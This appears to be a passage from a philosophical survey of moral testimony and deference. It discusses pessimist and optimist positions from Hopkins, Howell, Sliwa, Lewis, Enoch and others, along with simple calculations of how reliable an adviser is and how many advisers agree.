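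Gillian has three e-readers on board and can take one ashore. Two display an expert's moral beliefs on her glasses whenever she needs them. An expert here is just someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. The third contains a pill that would let her reason so fast in a crisis that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached on her own with plenty of time. She knows that the experts' conclusions are more likely to be true than hers would be even if she took the pill.

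Anyone who thinks we shouldn't believe moral experts would presumably have to recommend the pill. Reisner and Van Weelden find this hard to accept. They say the argument from moral worth has "an air of self-indulgence", because Gillian would do wrong more often in order to deserve more credit when she gets things right. They make a similar complaint about arguments from virtue. If Gillian refuses the expert's help for the sake of her character, the islanders facing her harpoon gun will suffer too.

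They also raise a puzzle about what could count as a reason against believing an expert. We normally think that reasons for belief are evidence. A reliable expert's word is evidence, so if evidence were all that mattered, Gillian would have reason to believe what the expert says. A pessimist who admits that there are experts, and that we can identify them, therefore has to hold that moral considerations can give us reasons for or against a belief regardless of the evidence. Reisner and Van Weelden call reasons that don't consist in evidence *pragmatic*, and they divide them into two kinds:

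- **Convergent reasons** don't pull a person away from the truth. Larry has an illness from which he will recover if he believes that he will, and otherwise won't. The benefit of believing it is a reason to believe it, and if he does, his belief will be true.
- **Non-convergent reasons** do pull against the truth or the evidence. Two sociologists at the altar know that they have a less than even chance of staying married. If nobody can sincerely promise what she expects not to do, they have a reason to believe against the evidence that they will stay together.

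Gillian's moral reasons for believing the expert are convergent, since she needs true moral beliefs to treat the islanders properly. The pessimist's reasons for not believing the expert are non-convergent, because following them will leave her with fewer true beliefs about what to do. Reisner and Van Weelden don't deny that non-convergent reasons exist. But they think pessimists have rarely noticed that they need them, and they doubt that such reasons could outweigh the evidence together with the moral case for getting things right.

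This is a serious problem for Hopkins, whose norm is about what to believe. Saying that the norm only requires Gillian to suspend judgement doesn't help him, since she would still be disregarding good evidence about how to treat people. The puzzle is much less of a problem for someone who thinks Gillian should take the expert e-reader but it would be better if she didn't need one. Reisner and Van Weelden grant that this milder view may be plausible, but call it uninteresting "in a certain sense".

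That seems too dismissive. They chose a case in which the stakes are high, there is no time, and the expert's reliability is beyond doubt, so a modest reason against deferring won't count for much. Such a reason may be enough to settle what to do when a man wonders whether to tell his brother that he dislikes the brother's fiancée, has all week to think about it, and knows nobody who is obviously a better judge.

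### What deferring does to character

Howell defends a view of this milder sort. He finds the agent who defers less than ideal, but he doesn't think that deferring is generally wrong or that the resulting actions are any worse. His explanation begins with what it takes to have a virtue. A generous woman reliably gives when she should, is glad to give, believes that she ought to, and has a sense of when a gift would be welcome. These things support one another. If she gave just as much but felt a selfish pang each time, she would be less generous than she seemed.

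A moral belief that someone gets by deferring may be unconnected to their feelings and desires. Howell compares it with being told that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. You can believe this because your friend knows about opera, even if the music doesn't move you and you have no desire to hear it again. Similarly, you could learn from Google Morals that you ought to give much of your money to the needy, yet feel no inclination to do it.

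The belief may also be unconnected to your other moral beliefs. If you don't know why early abortion is permissible, you may not know what to think about infanticide. You may also fail to notice that the only good reasons for your new belief count against something else you believe. Howell adds that such people seem erratic to others, because their praise and blame don't reflect a coherent view, and this makes them hard to trust.

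He thinks his explanation does better than one based on moral understanding, and he uses several invented characters to show it. Urkel has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and he can work out and justify everything else from the answers. Urkel can explain himself as well as anybody, but something is clearly wrong with him. Alastair is a well-trained ethicist with strong intuitions who has made a subtle mistake somewhere, so many of his conclusions are false. Nobody can understand why something is true if it isn't, so Alastair lacks understanding on those questions. Yet he doesn't have the fault that bothers us in people who defer, because his views, even if mistaken, fit with his feelings and with each other.

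Urkel is a strange case, however, and much of what is disturbing about him was there before he consulted Google. Howell accepts this, and says that the need to ask is sometimes what is worrying, because someone who has to find out whether suffering is bad must lack the feelings about it that most of us have. But that is a reason to worry about the person's condition, and Urkel would be no better off if he had refused to ask.

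Hills has two replies to the rest of Howell's argument. First, people who make up their own minds can have isolated beliefs too. Someone might judge by intuition alone that stem cell research is acceptable and never connect this belief with the rest of her moral outlook, just as she might be unmoved by a moral truth she has worked out for herself. Second, a belief that comes from testimony could fit in with everything else the hearer thinks. If it doesn't at first, trusting a reliable person could still be a step towards a more integrated outlook.

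An example from Nickel, which Fletcher (2016) discusses in *Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling*, supports the second reply. A friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol asks you for a loan to pay his rent. You suspect the money would only help him put off a crisis that might make him face his addiction. You can't decide, so you ask your mother, who says you should tell him he can have the money once he gets his life together. Fletcher points out that you and your mother probably agree about what matters here. You can take her answer as a sign of what she thinks the loan would do to your friend. Most adults have many beliefs of the form "if it would harm him, I shouldn't do it", and they can often connect a new verdict to these beliefs within seconds.

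Howell mostly claims that deferring doesn't *guarantee* the right feelings, motives and connections. Thinking for yourself doesn't guarantee them either, so he needs to claim that they are less likely to come with a belief you got from someone else. This is plausible when the verdict comes from an app, but less so when it comes from a mother who is obviously upset about your friend. Because this is a claim about how people develop, invented characters can illustrate it but not establish it.

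### Crisp on wisdom and regret

Roger Crisp connects virtue more closely with knowledge and understanding. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, he replies to Hallvard Lillehammer, who discusses the argument that relying on moral testimony is inconsistent with exercising true practical wisdom, and who doubts that such reliance is always objectionable. Crisp answers that pessimism doesn't require it to be objectionable overall, and he accepts that a virtuous person will properly rely on other people's views on some morally charged occasions. But he maintains that there is something regrettable about relying on moral testimony.

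"Regrettable" is useful here because people often regret things they were right to do. A doctor who leaves her daughter's birthday party to treat an emergency has nothing to apologise for, but it is still a pity that she had to go.

Crisp also thinks one can plausibly argue that someone who relies on moral testimony may thereby lack full autonomy. Howell doubts that autonomy explains the problem. Someone who defers can freely decide to do so, and once she knows what is right she is free to do it or not. She does depend on her adviser, but all our actions depend on things outside us. The two views are compatible if *full* autonomy involves working out your principles as well as choosing whether to act on them. But then the appeal to autonomy adds little to the complaint that the person hasn't worked things out for herself.

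### Feeling that something is wrong

Fletcher thinks explanations based on understanding and moral worth leave out how peculiar it is to *be* in the state of mind of someone who defers. If you ask where the stadium is, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a good answer, but if you ask whether it is wrong to watch boxing, "It's wrong. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. He adds that pure moral deference seems extremely rare, and he doubts this is because most people are eager to develop their moral understanding.

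He finds the same oddity outside morality. It is odd to judge a painting beautiful only because Ruth said so, or to let your doctor decide whether you would be better off giving up some athletic achievement for somewhat better health. Asking the doctor how to get healthier is not odd. Nobody's moral worth is at stake in these cases, so he looks for an explanation that covers all of them.

One possibility he develops concerns moral sentiments such as anger, guilt and resentment. He suggests that these are at least difficult to form on someone's bare word, and gives three reasons:

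- We feel them in response to features of a person or an action, so we need some idea of what those features are.
- We experience them as deserved. If a man's bigotry disgusts you, your disgust seems to you to be called for by what he did.
- We have less rational control over them than over our beliefs. You can't resent a stranger at will, even if it would get you tenure.

This would suit non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements are desire-like states rather than beliefs. If moral judgements are such sentiments, and it is hard to form these sentiments on someone's word, then it is hard to make moral judgements that way. Fletcher offers them this argument, but he also wants an explanation that moral realists can accept.

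A realist could say that Eleanor acquires the belief straight away and the feelings later or not at all, which isn't obviously a fault in her. In one of Fletcher's examples, a friend tells you that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can say what. You may well believe her, but you probably won't feel angry with the cousin. Your lack of feeling is sensible, and anger would be rather alarming, because you don't know whether he robbed a pensioner or forgot to feed a neighbour's cat. It would be more worrying if you heard the whole story and still felt nothing, but by then you would no longer be relying on your friend's verdict alone.

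### Being true to oneself

Andreas Mogensen explains the unease by appealing to authenticity, the ideal of being true to oneself. On his view, a person's moral beliefs are part of who she is in a way that her beliefs about street addresses aren't. If she takes her moral beliefs from someone else, she seems to be living by that person's values.

Mogensen's explanation fits some of the examples well. Howell's amnesiac, who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, is troubling even though the view was once his own. On Mogensen's explanation, this is because he no longer holds it. The explanation also accounts for why it seems worse to adopt a completely new value from a priest than to let the priest work out what your existing values imply.

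But Mogensen himself doubts the ideal of authenticity, and an example shows why one might. Suppose a man was raised to despise foreigners and still does. His wife tells him that it was wrong to refuse a room to a Romanian family, and he takes her word for it, against his own feelings. He is less true to himself than if he had ignored her, but he is a better man for it. Someone who values authenticity could reply that his *real* self was the part that listened to his wife. This would save the ideal, but it would also mean that deferring can be authentic, so authenticity would give us no objection to deference as such.

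Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, and Fileva are both pessimists about moral deference, but they reject most of the existing explanations of what is wrong with it. Both argue against explanations based on understanding and virtue. Covaci also argues against those based on authenticity, and Fileva against those based on feeling and autonomy.

### A man who looks everything up

Howell's character Gary is the best test of these arguments, because he defers out of concern for doing right. Unlike Urkel, Gary has moral intuitions, but he doesn't trust them. He lacks the skill and patience for moral theory, and he is afraid that studying it would make him like Alastair, who is articulate but wrong. So whenever a moral question comes up, he asks Google Morals and follows its answer.

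Howell rejects the explanation that Gary is neglecting his job as a moral agent. On that explanation, perhaps we should expect moral agents to work out what is right, just as we expect surgeons to know surgery. But we all have bodies, and nobody thinks that we are each obliged to be our own doctor. A surgeon who doubted his competence could resign, and we would think well of him. Gary can't resign from acting, but he can say that he never agreed to be a deep moral thinker and that the least he can do is make sure he acts correctly.

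Most of the harsher complaints don't work against Gary. He cares about right and wrong, so having to ask doesn't reveal the kind of defect it reveals in Urkel. His actions reflect well on him in at least one respect. Hopkins's norm would require him to set aside his best evidence about what he owes other people, and it is hard to see what he or they would gain. If authenticity matters, nothing suggests that Gary's desire to do right isn't his own.

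Howell agrees that Gary has an important virtue, since he wants true moral beliefs and is good at getting them. But he thinks that it is the only virtue Gary's actions express. Suppose Gary's sister is in hospital, and he asks the app whether he ought to visit her. It says yes, so he goes. If she finds out, she will probably be hurt, because she hoped he had come out of affection. This suggests an answer to the charge that worrying about virtue is self-indulgent. The kindness that is missing from Gary's visit matters to his sister as well as to his own moral record. (She would still rather he came than stayed at home, which is why the complaint is about Gary and not about the visit.)

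It also matters a great deal that Gary does this every time. If he had asked the app once, about a hard question, nobody would draw conclusions about his character. Covaci argues that philosophers are wrong to concentrate on isolated cases like that. She objects to *recurrent* deference, which she thinks is *pro tanto* bad insofar as it replaces practical deliberation. Each time Gary looks up an answer instead of thinking about what to do, he misses a chance to use and develop his capacity for deliberation, which she considers valuable both for what it helps us do and for its own sake.

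This seems to be the strongest of the complaints against someone as conscientious as Gary. It can hold even if none of his individual actions is wrong or worthless, and it explains why a habit can be worse than any of the acts that make it up, as with taking the lift to the second floor every day. But it doesn't mean he should ignore the app. He could write down his own answer and his reasons before he looks, and still follow the app when they disagree. He would then have done his own thinking even when he deferred, and he might realise on the way to the hospital that he hadn't needed to ask.

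## The case for deferring to a better moral judge

Few people have an app like Gary's, but most have a friend they consult when they can't tell what is right. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with taking such a friend's word. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's parents, who have less money than Tom's, have offered a sum that will cover less than half the cost. The couple know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay more, but they can't tell whether it would be fair to ask, so they consult a friend whose judgement they trust.

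Sliwa thinks a couple like this can have two good reasons to prefer the friend's judgement to their own. The first is bias. They will have to find whatever Tom's parents don't pay, so they would like the answer to be yes. People often know that they are biased without knowing how badly, and if they try to correct for it they may overcorrect. The other reason is that the friend may have a better eye for unfairness. Sliwa compares this to reading an X-ray, where a doctor has to see many pictures before she can tell harmless blotches from signs of disease. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice with fairness than an only child. (Karen Jones's Peter, who ought to trust his female housemates about what is sexist, is a well-known example of this kind.)

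Hills could say that Tom and Sara are taking moral *advice*, which she allows, because they will weigh what the friend tells them. Sliwa replies that the amount of weighing doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones. If a reliable doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for your headache, you shouldn't simply believe him, so ordinary testimony calls for some scrutiny too. And perhaps Tom and Sara should avoid further thought, since they could easily talk themselves back into the answer that saves them money. Sliwa concludes that moral advice is moral testimony about what to do. Sreenivasen (2023) remarks that people who draw sharp lines between advice, testimony and deference usually want to show that one of them is unobjectionable by separating it from the others.

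### What else is wrong in the standard cases

Sliwa agrees that many of the usual examples are disturbing, but she blames three other things.

One reason a moral question can be disturbing is that the person asking doesn't know something basic. Sam should not need to ring a friend to ask whether a drowning child matters more than his new suit, and Ron, who is angry with Tamara, should not need to ask his rabbi whether he may kill her. But both men are right to ask, because they judge so badly that almost anyone would do better, just as almost anyone can help a severely colour-blind person with colours. Factual questions can be disturbing in the same way. Mark, a sexist student, sees clever women in all his classes and still has to ask a male friend whether women are less intelligent than men. His question reflects badly on him, but nobody takes it to show that factual testimony is suspect.

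Eleanor's case differs from Sam's because the ethics of eating meat is hard. Sliwa thinks the trouble is that thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about it, so a friend who is reliable in general may not be reliable on this question. Similarly, someone who has bought a supposed Monet and finds that distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine can't settle the matter by picking one of them.

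The remaining problem is that people may defer from an ulterior motive. Susan asks her mother about every hard moral decision so that she can blame her when it turns out badly. John, who works in a laboratory, lets his partner interpret all the data for the same reason. Eleanor would also have an ulterior motive if she were an anxious teenager who wanted to know what her friends thought about meat only so that she could agree with them.

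Fileva suspects that this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. If a moral question is uncontroversial, something is wrong with an adult who has to ask it, and if it is controversial, she can't rely on the answer. It is then unclear when she could properly rely on testimony at all. But the wedding question seems to fall between the two. It isn't obvious whether the couple may ask Tom's parents for more, but people don't divide into rival camps over it either. Many moral questions that people ask their friends are like this.

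### Truths that any adult should know

Daniel Groll and Jason Decker developed a similar explanation in 2014. As Fileva reports it, they distinguish *normal* moral knowledge, which we expect any ordinary adult to have, from the rest. An example is the knowledge that burning cats for fun is wrong. An adult who believes this only because someone told him has a defect, just as he would if he believed that 2 + 2 = 4 only because someone told him. On other questions, they say, relying on testimony is "perfectly consistent with being a well-functioning agent". If they are right, the apparent contrast between moral and factual deference comes from comparing easy moral questions with hard factual ones.

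They also discuss knowledge that goes with a particular role. It is off-putting for a surgeon to ask a colleague how to perform a common operation, though a patient could ask the same question without embarrassment. We could extend their explanation to Eleanor by saying that every adult has the role of moral agent and should know what goes with it. But Lewis (2019) points out in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* that many moral questions are hard and that we don't expect people to know the answers.

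Fileva objects to Groll and Decker first that people are uneasy about deference on complex moral questions as well as easy ones, and second that we expect moral agents to *try* to answer moral questions for themselves, however much they already know. The second objection is more a description of the pessimist's view than a defense of it, since Groll and Decker could ask why we should expect this about fairness and not about arithmetic. The first is more troublesome for them, because if people are still uneasy when the question is hard and the person asking is sensible, Groll and Decker need another explanation for the unease.

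### Lewis's reply

Lewis's main claim is that no explanation of this type, and no combination of them, covers all the troubling cases. He begins with Sliwa's examples of advice, including Anna, a journalist who is about to travel to a dangerous area. If she tells her family where she is going they will be extremely worried, but she is afraid that dodging their questions would amount to lying. She asks a friend. Lewis thinks the example doesn't say enough about what Anna does with the answer, and that there are three ways to complete it:

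- She treats her friend's opinion as one piece of evidence and weighs it against the rest. In that case she isn't deferring in the sense that bothers pessimists.
- She defers because she has to decide soon, or because a lot is at stake, or because she can't trust her own judgement. Pessimists can accept this, since they think there is *a* reason against deferring, which other reasons can outweigh.
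- She comes to believe outright that she ought to tell her family, solely because her friend said so, and will go on believing it unless she gets a reason to stop. Lewis finds this just as troubling as what Eleanor does.

Sliwa has an answer to the first option. If Tom and Sara treat their friend's opinion as evidence and weigh it against their own reasons for asking Tom's parents, they bring back the bias they went to the friend to escape, because their self-interest has inflated those reasons. Lewis does allow complete deference when time is short or the stakes are high. But where bias is the only problem, he allows it only if the person can't rationally assess her other evidence. Many people who suspect themselves of bias can assess the evidence, but not very well.

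The third option is a fair test of whether anything odd remains once we remove Sliwa's three problems. Anna isn't ignorant of anything basic, there is no public controversy about what she should tell her family, and she isn't looking for someone to blame. To me, at least, her belief seems much less troubling than Lewis says, and the odd part seems to be that she might never think about it again.

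Knutzen makes this point more generally in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. He holds that it is usually worse to *sustain* a moral belief on testimony than to *form* it that way. Suppose you tell him that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and twenty years later he still believes it only because you said so. That would be disappointing, but it would be fine if he still relied only on your word for a belief about their mating habits. Ignorance, controversy and bad motives don't explain this difference, so it is some evidence that Sliwa's list is incomplete. But an objection to sustaining moral beliefs on testimony is much more limited than the one that began the debate, because it doesn't count against taking a friend's word in the first place.

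Lewis also objects to each of the explanations in turn. Against the appeal to controversy, he says a claim is controversial only relative to a group. Evolution is controversial among evangelical Christians, but nobody minds if you trust a biologist about it. He suspects the vast majority of moral philosophers think it is permissible to gamble, or to divorce because you have fallen out of love, yet he thinks it would still be troubling to defer to them completely. He adds that there is nothing objectionable about how a man forms his belief on a controversial matter when he reads a sound argument against eating meat and is persuaded. But Sliwa can accept this, since she claimed that controversy makes a friend's *word* a poor guide, not that it makes every belief on the subject suspect.

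Lewis's best example is Andy, who wants to know whether euthanasia is permissible. Andy knows a moral philosopher who has given him many verdicts. Each time, he investigated for himself and came to agree with her. This time he just believes her. Lewis thinks that Andy gains knowledge, since he didn't choose her at random, but that his deference is still troubling. Nobody would mind if Andy stopped checking his accountant's figures after ten correct tax returns. Anyone who minds his deference to the philosopher needs an explanation that Sliwa hasn't given.

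*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems odd when the person deferred to is no better placed than oneself. Lewis replies by considering groups. Suppose one of ten equally good judges of a moral question thinks an act is permissible, and the other nine, having judged independently, tell her that it isn't. The nine together are more likely to be right than she is, but Lewis thinks it would still be off-putting for her simply to adopt their view. If each of the ten is right 70% of the time on questions like this, and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds are almost 900 to 1 that the nine are right. Adopting their view may be off-putting, but it is hard to believe that she ought to keep her own.

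So Lewis gives pessimists some reason to think that their unease isn't merely a confusion, though he claims only that their view is defensible. Whether people should act on the unease is a separate question.

### Enoch's argument from risk

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, accepts that there is something "fishy" about moral deference and argues that it can be a duty anyway. The argument, in outline, is this:

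1. Other things equal, you are morally required to minimise the risk that you will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes you have good reason to think that another person is more likely than you are to be right about a moral question.
3. In such a case, you run less risk of acting wrongly if you follow her judgement than if you follow your own.
4. So, other things equal, you are then morally required to defer to her.

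A summary of the paper, *Moral Deference*, adds that deferring in such cases can be admirable as well as obligatory. Fileva reports that Enoch's example of a question on which it matters a great deal to be right is whether a war is just. Suppose a member of parliament has to vote tomorrow on whether to send troops abroad, and is inclined to vote yes. She voted for three earlier wars that she now thinks were unjust. A colleague who knew no more about the facts opposed all three, for reasons she came to accept, and he thinks this war is unjust too. If she votes yes anyway because she would rather make up her own mind, she risks other people's lives. Knutzen, himself a moderate pessimist, says that refusing to defer in such cases can be "unjustified recklessness".

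One might doubt the step from 3 to 4. The member can reduce her risk by *voting* as her colleague advises, whatever she believes, so the argument directly supports deference in action. A pessimist such as Lewis, who objects mainly to deferential belief, could tell her to vote no and keep an open mind about the war. This position is consistent but slightly strained. She thinks her colleague is probably right, and it would be odd for that to decide her vote but not influence her opinion.

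Harman (2015) raises a more basic objection to the first premise. She denies that being uncertain about morality changes what you should do. If an act is in fact morally required, you should do it, even if you give some weight to a moral view that condemns it. She argues that if moral risk mattered in this way, people convinced of a false moral view would be blameless when they acted on it, and they aren't.

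Enoch could reply that a duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing gives nobody an excuse. If a man is certain of a false moral view and acts on it after ignoring a friend he had every reason to think a better judge, he has broken that duty as well as whatever other duty his action violates. Harman also doesn't need to tell the member of parliament to ignore her colleague. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) holds that we can gain moral knowledge from testimony. If the war is unjust, the member ought to vote against it, and she may learn from her colleague that it is unjust.

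### How much understanding would have to be worth

Pessimists can deny that other things are equal, because they think something is lost when a person defers. Suppose you are right about 70% of a certain kind of moral decision and your adviser about 90%. Over 100 decisions, you will act wrongly 30 times if you rely on yourself and 10 times if you rely on her, so the loss from deferring would have to outweigh 20 additional wrong acts to justify relying on yourself.

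Suppose a right act done on her word is worth 1, a right act done from your own understanding is worth 1 + *v*, and a wrong act is worth 0. Relying on yourself then gives 70(1 + *v*), and deferring gives 90, so relying on yourself is better only if *v* is more than 20/70, or about 0.29. In general, if your reliability is *p* and your adviser's is *q*, relying on yourself is better only if *v* is more than (*q* − *p*)/*p*.

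The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Relying on yourself is better only if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.29 |
| Your adviser is right 75% of the time | 0.07 |
| Only half of your right answers come from understanding | 0.57 |
| Each wrong act counts as −1 | 0.57 |
| Each wrong act counts as −10 | 3.14 |
| You think first, then follow your adviser if you disagree | 2.86 |

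If an adviser's moral judgment is only slightly better than yours, a small preference for understanding is enough to justify relying on yourself. But if wrong acts do serious harm, understanding would have to be worth several times as much as acting rightly to justify self-reliance.

The last row describes what Gary could do if he wrote down his own answer before looking at the app. If the two of you make your mistakes independently, you will both be right 63 times out of 100. So you act rightly 90 times, and on 63 of those occasions you also have your own reasons. That total is 90 + 63*v*, against 70 + 70*v* if you ignore her. Most of what pessimists value in self-reliance is therefore available to someone who also listens to a better judge. (This assumes that having your own reasons counts even though you would have followed her if you had disagreed.)

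Sliwa would question whether *v* should be positive. If Sam suspects that his friend is a better judge and decides for himself anyway, he may still save the child, but Sliwa thinks he deserves blame for risking the child's life. She compares Sam, if he defers, to a poor swimmer who shouts to a friend to jump in. It would be strange to worry about whether the swimmer gets full moral credit for the rescue.

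### Why some pessimists refuse to trade

This calculation can't account for Robert Hopkins's norm against using moral testimony. Under that norm, you have no right to a moral belief whose grounds you don't grasp, even if the belief is probably true. Other pessimists might object that the calculation treats understanding as extra value added to single acts. On Howell's view, someone who defers mainly lacks a character in which beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and you can't measure the value of such a character by adding up a hundred decisions.

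These are reasons to doubt that one number can represent what is lost by deferring, but they don't show that the loss is always too great. The member of parliament would have to tell the people harmed by her vote that she had declined to use a better guide, and her own integrity would be a weak explanation.

Knutzen thinks competent adults have a standing reason to think for themselves about morality, and that this reason can still apply when others outweigh it. So the member may be right to defer and still reasonably feel uneasy about it. He adds that people need to defer straight away only when the matter is urgent. If the vote were in six months, she could suspend judgement and read about the war. But he accepts that moral reflection takes time, and that some people have more important things to do.

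### Enoch on why deference still seems fishy

Enoch's own explanation of the unease relies on a distinction between caring about what is right *de dicto* and *de re*, and doesn't try to debunk the unease. A person who cares *de dicto* wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, while a person who cares *de re* cares about the particular things that make acts right or wrong, such as the civilians who will die if the bombing goes ahead. Enoch thinks the emotions connected with moral judgement are roughly *de re*. If the member of parliament learns from her colleague only that the war is unjust, she can be glad that she didn't vote for it, but she has no particular injustice to be angry about.

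Fletcher gives a similar explanation that also appeals to feelings, but Enoch extends his own to what he calls *opaque evidence*, which is evidence that something is wrong that doesn't show why. Testimony is only one example. Howell's amnesiac, who discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, also has opaque evidence, and that may be why his case is troubling even though nobody else has told him what to think.

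Fileva objects that people often make moral judgements without the appropriate emotion, and we don't criticise the judgements for it. Someone can judge on good grounds that a calamity in a distant country is terrible without being distraught. Enoch could reply that this person also falls short of an ideal, as people very often do. But then his explanation wouldn't separate people who defer from everyone else as sharply as the unease about Eleanor seems to. It fits better with his claim that deferring is sometimes a duty, since a person can lack the ideal feelings about a war and still be obliged to vote against it.

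### The parallel with art

According to the summary of Enoch's paper, the same uneasiness extends to other normative domains, where we judge what is good or what someone should do. If so, it doesn't come from anything specific to morality. However, *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deferring seems perfectly appropriate in etiquette and logic, which are also normative domains.

Art is the most discussed parallel. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?* gives the example of James, who has never listened to Holst's *The Planets*. If a friend tells him that "Mars" is the first movement, he knows that it is, but many people hesitate to say that he can know "Mars" is ominous in the same way. Hills has extended her account to such cases, arguing that James lacks *aesthetic* understanding, which he would need to appreciate the music for the right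 reasons. According to the paper, this probably works less well than it does for morality, because a person's moral character is central to how we judge her, whereas aesthetic virtue is a much less familiar idea and may not be important enough to explain people's hesitation.

Many philosophers explain the aesthetic cases by saying that you can't properly judge a work of art unless you have experienced it yourself. This explanation has no plausible moral counterpart, since we condemn crimes based on newspaper reports, and judges rule on crimes they didn't witness.

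Some aesthetic testimony seems unobjectionable. In an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, a teacher tells a parent that rap is a valuable form of music for her child to study, and the parent can take the teacher's word even if she can't appreciate rap herself. Daniel Wodak argues that such testimony gives us at least some reason to approve of things. If a reliable person tells you something is a beautiful song, you have more reason to approve of it than if she tells you only that it's a song. Wodak admits that this doesn't explain why it still seems fishy to rely on her.

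So art and morality seem to have something in common, perhaps the close connection between judgement and feeling that Enoch and Fletcher both emphasise, but a single explanation probably doesn't cover both. They also differ in how much it matters to be right. The paper reports Hills's view that we have stronger reasons to trust testimony about morality than about art. If James refuses to take anyone's word about Holst, he may miss a good concert. He can accept that risk in order to make up his own mind, but the member of parliament can't accept the risk of being wrong about the war for the same reason.

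## How to tell who is a reliable moral judge

The member of parliament has unusually good evidence about her colleague's judgment, because she came to agree with him about three earlier wars. Most people who want moral advice know much less about the people they could ask. Enoch's argument from risk applies to them only if they have good reason to think that someone is a better judge than they are.

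### Checking a forecaster and checking a friend

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath contrasts moral advisers with weather apps. If an app says it will rain in the next half hour, you can go outside and see, without knowing any meteorology or consulting a second app. Cobblers may have rival theories of shoemaking, but their customers can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. But suppose Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give you different answers to a moral question. McGrath thinks you would have to use your own moral judgement to tell which of them is right, and that isn't an independent check.

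Philosophers call this the *credentials problem* and often put it as a dilemma. If Eleanor can already tell which moral verdicts are correct, she doesn't need an adviser, but if she can't, she has no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

The dilemma overlooks that people can judge some moral questions well and others badly. Eleanor may recognise cruelty in an office but not know what to think about farms, and she can check her friend's judgement about offices before trusting it about farms. McGrath herself thinks that morality differs from the weather only in degree, since unrest, for example, may be some evidence that a society is unjust. Some philosophers also suggest looking at how people's lives go after they take someone's advice. But good advice can make your life worse. If a friend persuaded you to report your employer for fraud, for instance, you might lose your job.

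Hills replied to the shortage of moral experts that Eleanor only needs someone who is right about this question. Such a person is easier to find, since a friend could be a good judge of promises even if she is a bad judge of money. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral Expertise*, similarly argue that the case against moral expertise looks stronger than it is because critics concentrate on overall verdicts about what is right. If someone is very good at noticing when a joke humiliates a person, a hearer could rely on her for that and do the rest of the thinking herself. But Eleanor still needs a reason to think that her friend is right about meat, and a good record on other subjects provides one only if the subjects are alike.

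In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, experts are even harder to find, since Eleanor could recognise one only if she knew which theory was correct. McGrath, by contrast, points out that Aristotle's wise person simply sees what a situation calls for, and thinks such a person could be an expert even if there were no correct principles to know.

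An adviser also has to be honest. *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* (Driver 2006) gives the example of Satan, who might know more about morality than any of us, but whose advice it would be unwise to follow.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose Eleanor thinks eating meat is equally likely to be wrong or permissible. Her friend judges questions like this correctly 80% of the time, both when the act is wrong and when it is permissible. Out of 100 such questions, the act is wrong in 50, and the friend says so in 40 of them. The act is permissible in the other 50, but the friend mistakenly calls it wrong in 10. So the friend calls 50 acts wrong and is right about 40 of them. If she says eating meat is wrong, Eleanor should be 80% confident that it is.

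Now a second person who is right 80% of the time also tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second will agree with the first in 32 of the 40 cases in which the first is right, and in 2 of the 10 in which the first is mistaken. They are therefore right in 32 of the 34 cases in which they agree, so Eleanor's confidence should rise to about 0.94.

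But if the second person just repeats what the first one said, she will agree in all 50 cases, and Eleanor's confidence should stay at 0.80. Most real advisers fall between these extremes. Two friends who went to the same school and read the same newspaper are partly independent, while agreement among ten people who all watched the same documentary about farming may provide little more evidence than the documentary itself.

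### Choosing people who agree with you

Eleanor doesn't know that her friend is right 80% of the time, so she might look for a good judge by seeing who usually agrees with her. Suppose she is right on about 60% of yes-or-no moral questions and an independent judge is right on 90%. They will both be right on 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.9) and both be wrong on 4% (0.4 × 0.1), so they will agree on 58%. Someone who makes exactly the same errors as Eleanor is also right only 60% of the time, but he will agree with her on every question, so she will choose him if she goes by agreement.

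The last column of this table shows what would happen if Eleanor were right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing:

| Adviser | Agreement if Eleanor is right 60% of the time | Agreement if Eleanor is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 58% | 42% |
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 52% | 48% |
| Shares all her errors | 100% | 100% |

Pierson worries that people who are unreliable about morality will pick advisers who are also unreliable, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide. The figures partly support her worry. If Eleanor does worse than chance, she will agree less often with better judges, even when everyone's errors are independent. If she does somewhat better than chance, she will agree more often with better judges, but the difference is so small that she would need several hundred questions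 to notice it. In both cases, if she judges people by how often they agree with her, she will rate the person who shares her mistakes highest.

### Indirect signs of a good judge

Training is one sign people look for. McGrath discusses five criteria that Singer proposed for moral experts: they reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts, and have time to think. She objects that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet the criteria far better than such a student, yet they contradict each other on all kinds of moral questions.

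In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) argues that moral philosophers are significantly more reliable about morality than the average person. He starts with our future selves because Driver suspects that many people resist the idea of moral experts for fear of losing control, and this fear doesn't arise when we defer to ourselves. Suppose you have to decide whether you may accept a certain job. You collect information, think about similar cases, and talk to people you respect, because you expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers have done much more of this, and colleagues have criticised their results.

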